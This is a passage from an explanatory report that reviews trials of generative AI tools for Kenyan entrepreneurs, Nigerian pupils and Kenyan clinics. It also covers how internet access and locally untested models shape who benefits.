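| 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, 2023 | GPT-4 | An AI business adviser to consult whenever they liked |
| 1,328 Nigerian pupils, 2024 | GPT-4, through Microsoft Copilot | After-school sessions with an AI tutor and a trained teacher |
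| 103 Kenyan clinicians, 2025 | GPT-4o | Automatic checks inside the clinic's record system |

The entrepreneurs' trial comes closest to measuring the effect of access alone. The pupils also got a teacher's supervision and extra study time. The clinicians' tool checked their notes as they worked, so they didn't have to decide when to ask for help.

### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave 322 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and used another 318 owners as a control group. The businesses sold food or clothes, kept livestock or offered services, and earned an average profit of about 19,550 shillings (roughly $140) a month.

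The owners asked practical questions. A coffee vendor wanted to know how to refuse customers credit politely, and a hotel owner asked what to do about staff who might be stealing. The researchers surveyed everyone about their revenue and profit three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards.

The adviser had no clear effect on average, but owners whose earlier results were below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while those above the median may have done more than 15% better.

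The evidence that the adviser hurt weaker businesses is more convincing than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. The appendix by Otis and colleagues reports p-values of 0.02 for the losses and 0.09 for the gains, after correcting for testing several results at once. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this large if the adviser had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

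Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to lie in which suggestions they followed. Much of the advice was generic. In the researchers' illustration, an owner who cuts prices as advised may lose money, while the owner of a gaming business who chooses to rent out new accessories may gain. Choosing between such suggestions takes business judgement, which a struggling owner may lack. The researchers found no clear change in management practices, use of technology or the other possible explanations they asked about.

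Participants were not typical Kenyan traders. Their average age was 26, 53% had completed college, and 36% already used ChatGPT at least once a week. Because owners in the control group could also use ChatGPT, the trial measured what the adviser added to AI that was already available. The trial also ended only a few months after the adviser's launch, too soon to show whether weaker owners would learn from their mistakes.

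### Tutoring in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial had much more encouraging results. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) studied pupils of about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City. They ran a lottery among volunteers for an after-school English programme of twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks.

Pupils worked in pairs at a shared computer. Each session began with a prepared prompt instructing the chatbot to act as a tutor and help pupils work out answers for themselves. Teachers with three days' training kept the pupils on task and warned them that the chatbot could make mistakes. Power cuts and internet failures were common, but most sessions went ahead.

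Winning the lottery raised English scores by 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.10 to 0.37). A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and a gain of 0.24 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The often-quoted overall gain of 0.31 is less useful because that test also included questions about AI, which the lottery winners had just spent six weeks using. Their scores on the ordinary end-of-term English exam rose by 0.21 standard deviations.

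These are large effects for such a short programme. In a review of education trials from poorer countries, the typical (median) programme raised test scores by only 0.10 standard deviations. But older educational software has produced similar gains. In India, an after-school programme that adapted to each pupil's level raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations in Hindi and 0.37 in maths over four and a half months.

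A weakness of the Nigerian trial is that many pupils never took the final test. About 64% of lottery winners took it, compared with 50% of the control group. If the winners who stayed away were the weaker ones, the programme would look better than it was. The researchers checked this using Lee bounds. The most pessimistic version discards the highest-scoring winners, here about a fifth of those tested, until both groups have the same participation rate. The effect remained positive and statistically significant.

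The result also depended heavily on one school, which supplied about a third of the pupils. Without it, the overall effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16. De Simone and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample mainly makes an estimate less precise and does not explain why it halved.

The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI. Lottery winners were offered 18 extra hours of supervised English, which might have helped even without AI, while the control group had only its normal lessons. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial that dealt with this problem by giving everyone the same maximum study time, though its 211 participants were undergraduates in the United States, a high-income country. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an immediate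 test and 0.21 higher a week later. The benefit faded for students who had let AI write their essays.

Supervision may therefore matter a lot. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Türkiye in which an AI model could harm pupils' learning in maths if they relied on it too much. Results were better when the model's instructions were designed to protect learning.

Stronger pupils and those from better-off families gained more from the Nigerian programme, although weaker and poorer pupils gained too. For many of the poorest, the programme was one of their first experiences with a computer. Girls gained more than boys, but the researchers caution that one low-scoring girls' school may explain this result.

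De Simone and colleagues estimate that pupils learned as much in the six weeks as they would in 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure is large partly because pupils in these schools usually learn little in a year. The prediction that a full year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations is much less certain, because it assumes that pupils would keep improving at the same rate for six times as long.

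### Automatic checks in Kenyan clinics

In many Kenyan clinics, patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often can't consult a senior doctor. Penda Health, a network of clinics around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads these officers' notes and warns them of possible mistakes.

An early study by Penda and OpenAI, covering nearly 40,000 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. But fewer errors do not necessarily make patients healthier, and OpenAI had an interest in a good result.

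Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and followed the patients for 14 days. The main outcome was how many patients suffered "treatment failure", a combined measure of bad outcomes that an expert panel assessed.

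| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients included in the analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The treatment failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the trial's estimated odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients.

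The tool did improve officers' records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that officers with the tool were more likely to write complete notes and to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But it made no clear difference to antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

Clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's most serious warnings. The experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 such warnings to be entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% of them fully and another 57% in part. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

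Treatment failure was also rare, which left little room for improvement. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A few such cases could matter greatly to the families without noticeably changing the average across nearly 10,000 patients.

The tool could be worthwhile even if its effect is small, because it is so cheap to run. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the model cost $0.04 per patient. If that estimate is right, the model's cost per avoided failure would be about $8:

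($0.04 × 1,000) / 5 = $8

This leaves out the cost of software and staff, and the true effect could be zero. To reliably detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, a trial would need at least 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had.

Few other studies help settle the question. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

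### Whether newer models would change the results

All three trials used models that were at least two years old by late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated any of the trials with a newer model. A current model would probably give better business advice than GPT-4 did and make fewer mistakes in its medical warnings.

In both Kenyan trials, the results depended more on how people used the advice than on its quality. Strong and weak entrepreneurs received similar advice but chose differently from it, and clinicians did not act on warnings that experts considered sound. A newer model would help most if it changed those decisions, perhaps by asking a struggling shopkeeper more questions before making a suggestion. A clinic might benefit as much from requiring clinicians to record why they rejected a serious warning.

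AI can also help less-skilled people directly when the task is clearly defined. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a Spanish-language experiment in which adults with different levels of education completed the same task with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Contractor and Reyes report that participants with less education improved with the assistant and kept some of the gain on a later task without it.

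This result is compatible with the one from Kenya. In a well-defined task, most of the assistant's suggestions are useful, so a person gains by following them. A business owner, however, has to choose among many plausible suggestions, some of them harmful. AI may therefore narrow gaps between workers who do the same routine job but widen gaps between people who run their own businesses.

### How much connectivity explains

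The World Bank calls affordable, reliable internet access the gateway to AI, and lists computing power, local data and skills as the other requirements. Microsoft puts connectivity, electricity and basic digital skills first, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

The effect of expanding internet access on AI use depends on how many people are still offline. In Brazil, the share of people online passed 90% for the first time in 2025, according to TeleSíntese's *Uso da internet supera 90% da população pela primeira vez* (2026). If 32% of internet users use AI, that is about 29% of the population. Even if new users took up AI at the same rate, connecting everyone else would raise that share only to 32%. In a country with 54% of people online, the average for lower-middle-income countries, the same calculation gives a rise from 17%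 to 32%.

Some people are offline because they lack skills, not access. The most common reason Brazilians give for not using the internet is that they don't know how. Lack of skill also keeps many internet users from using AI, and 65% of those non-users with only elementary education gave it as a reason. Firms in the World Bank's data mostly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs as obstacles.

Most workers whose jobs AI could make more productive already had internet access, according to a study reported by People Matters. The study identified 441.8 million such jobs across many countries, of which about 15% (66.9 million) were held by people without internet access. That share is far higher in low-income countries such as Mali.

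A connection can also be too limited for regular use. In Brazil, 39% of mobile phone owners had run out of data in the previous three months. Many of them could then open only certain apps, such as those whose data a sponsor pays for. They count as internet users but may be unable to open a chatbot for part of the month. Mobile data costs much more relative to income in low-income countries, where a 5 GB package takes more than 15% of an average person's budget, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

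Connectivity does more to explain who can start using AI than who benefits from it. In the Kenyan trial, all the entrepreneurs had access to the same AI adviser, but some appear to have lost money by following its advice. In the Nigerian trial, pupils had unreliable power and internet, yet their scores rose in a programme that gave them a teacher and a timetable.

### Tools that fail on local patients

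A tool can also fail because its developers trained it on different people. For example, the developers of the skin-disease app that did badly in Uganda, a low-income country, had measured its accuracy mostly on light-skinned patients. According to Under Development, the app's five suggestions never included the right diagnosis for Ugandan patients with fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample. Training clinic staff to follow this app more closely would have made care worse, whereas the Penda trial suggests that such training improves care with AI Consult.

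The Ugandan app was a specialised image classifier, but general models can fail in the same way. Under Development also reports that 2025 models scored below 20% on a West African dataset of neglected diseases, including leprosy and Buruli ulcer, which rarely appear in training data. GPT-4o did much better in Nairobi, where it worked from written notes and most patients had common infections. A health ministry therefore cannot assume that a model that works well in one African clinic will work in another. It would need to test the model on its own patients and check the results for each disease, since a good average can hide complete failure on one.
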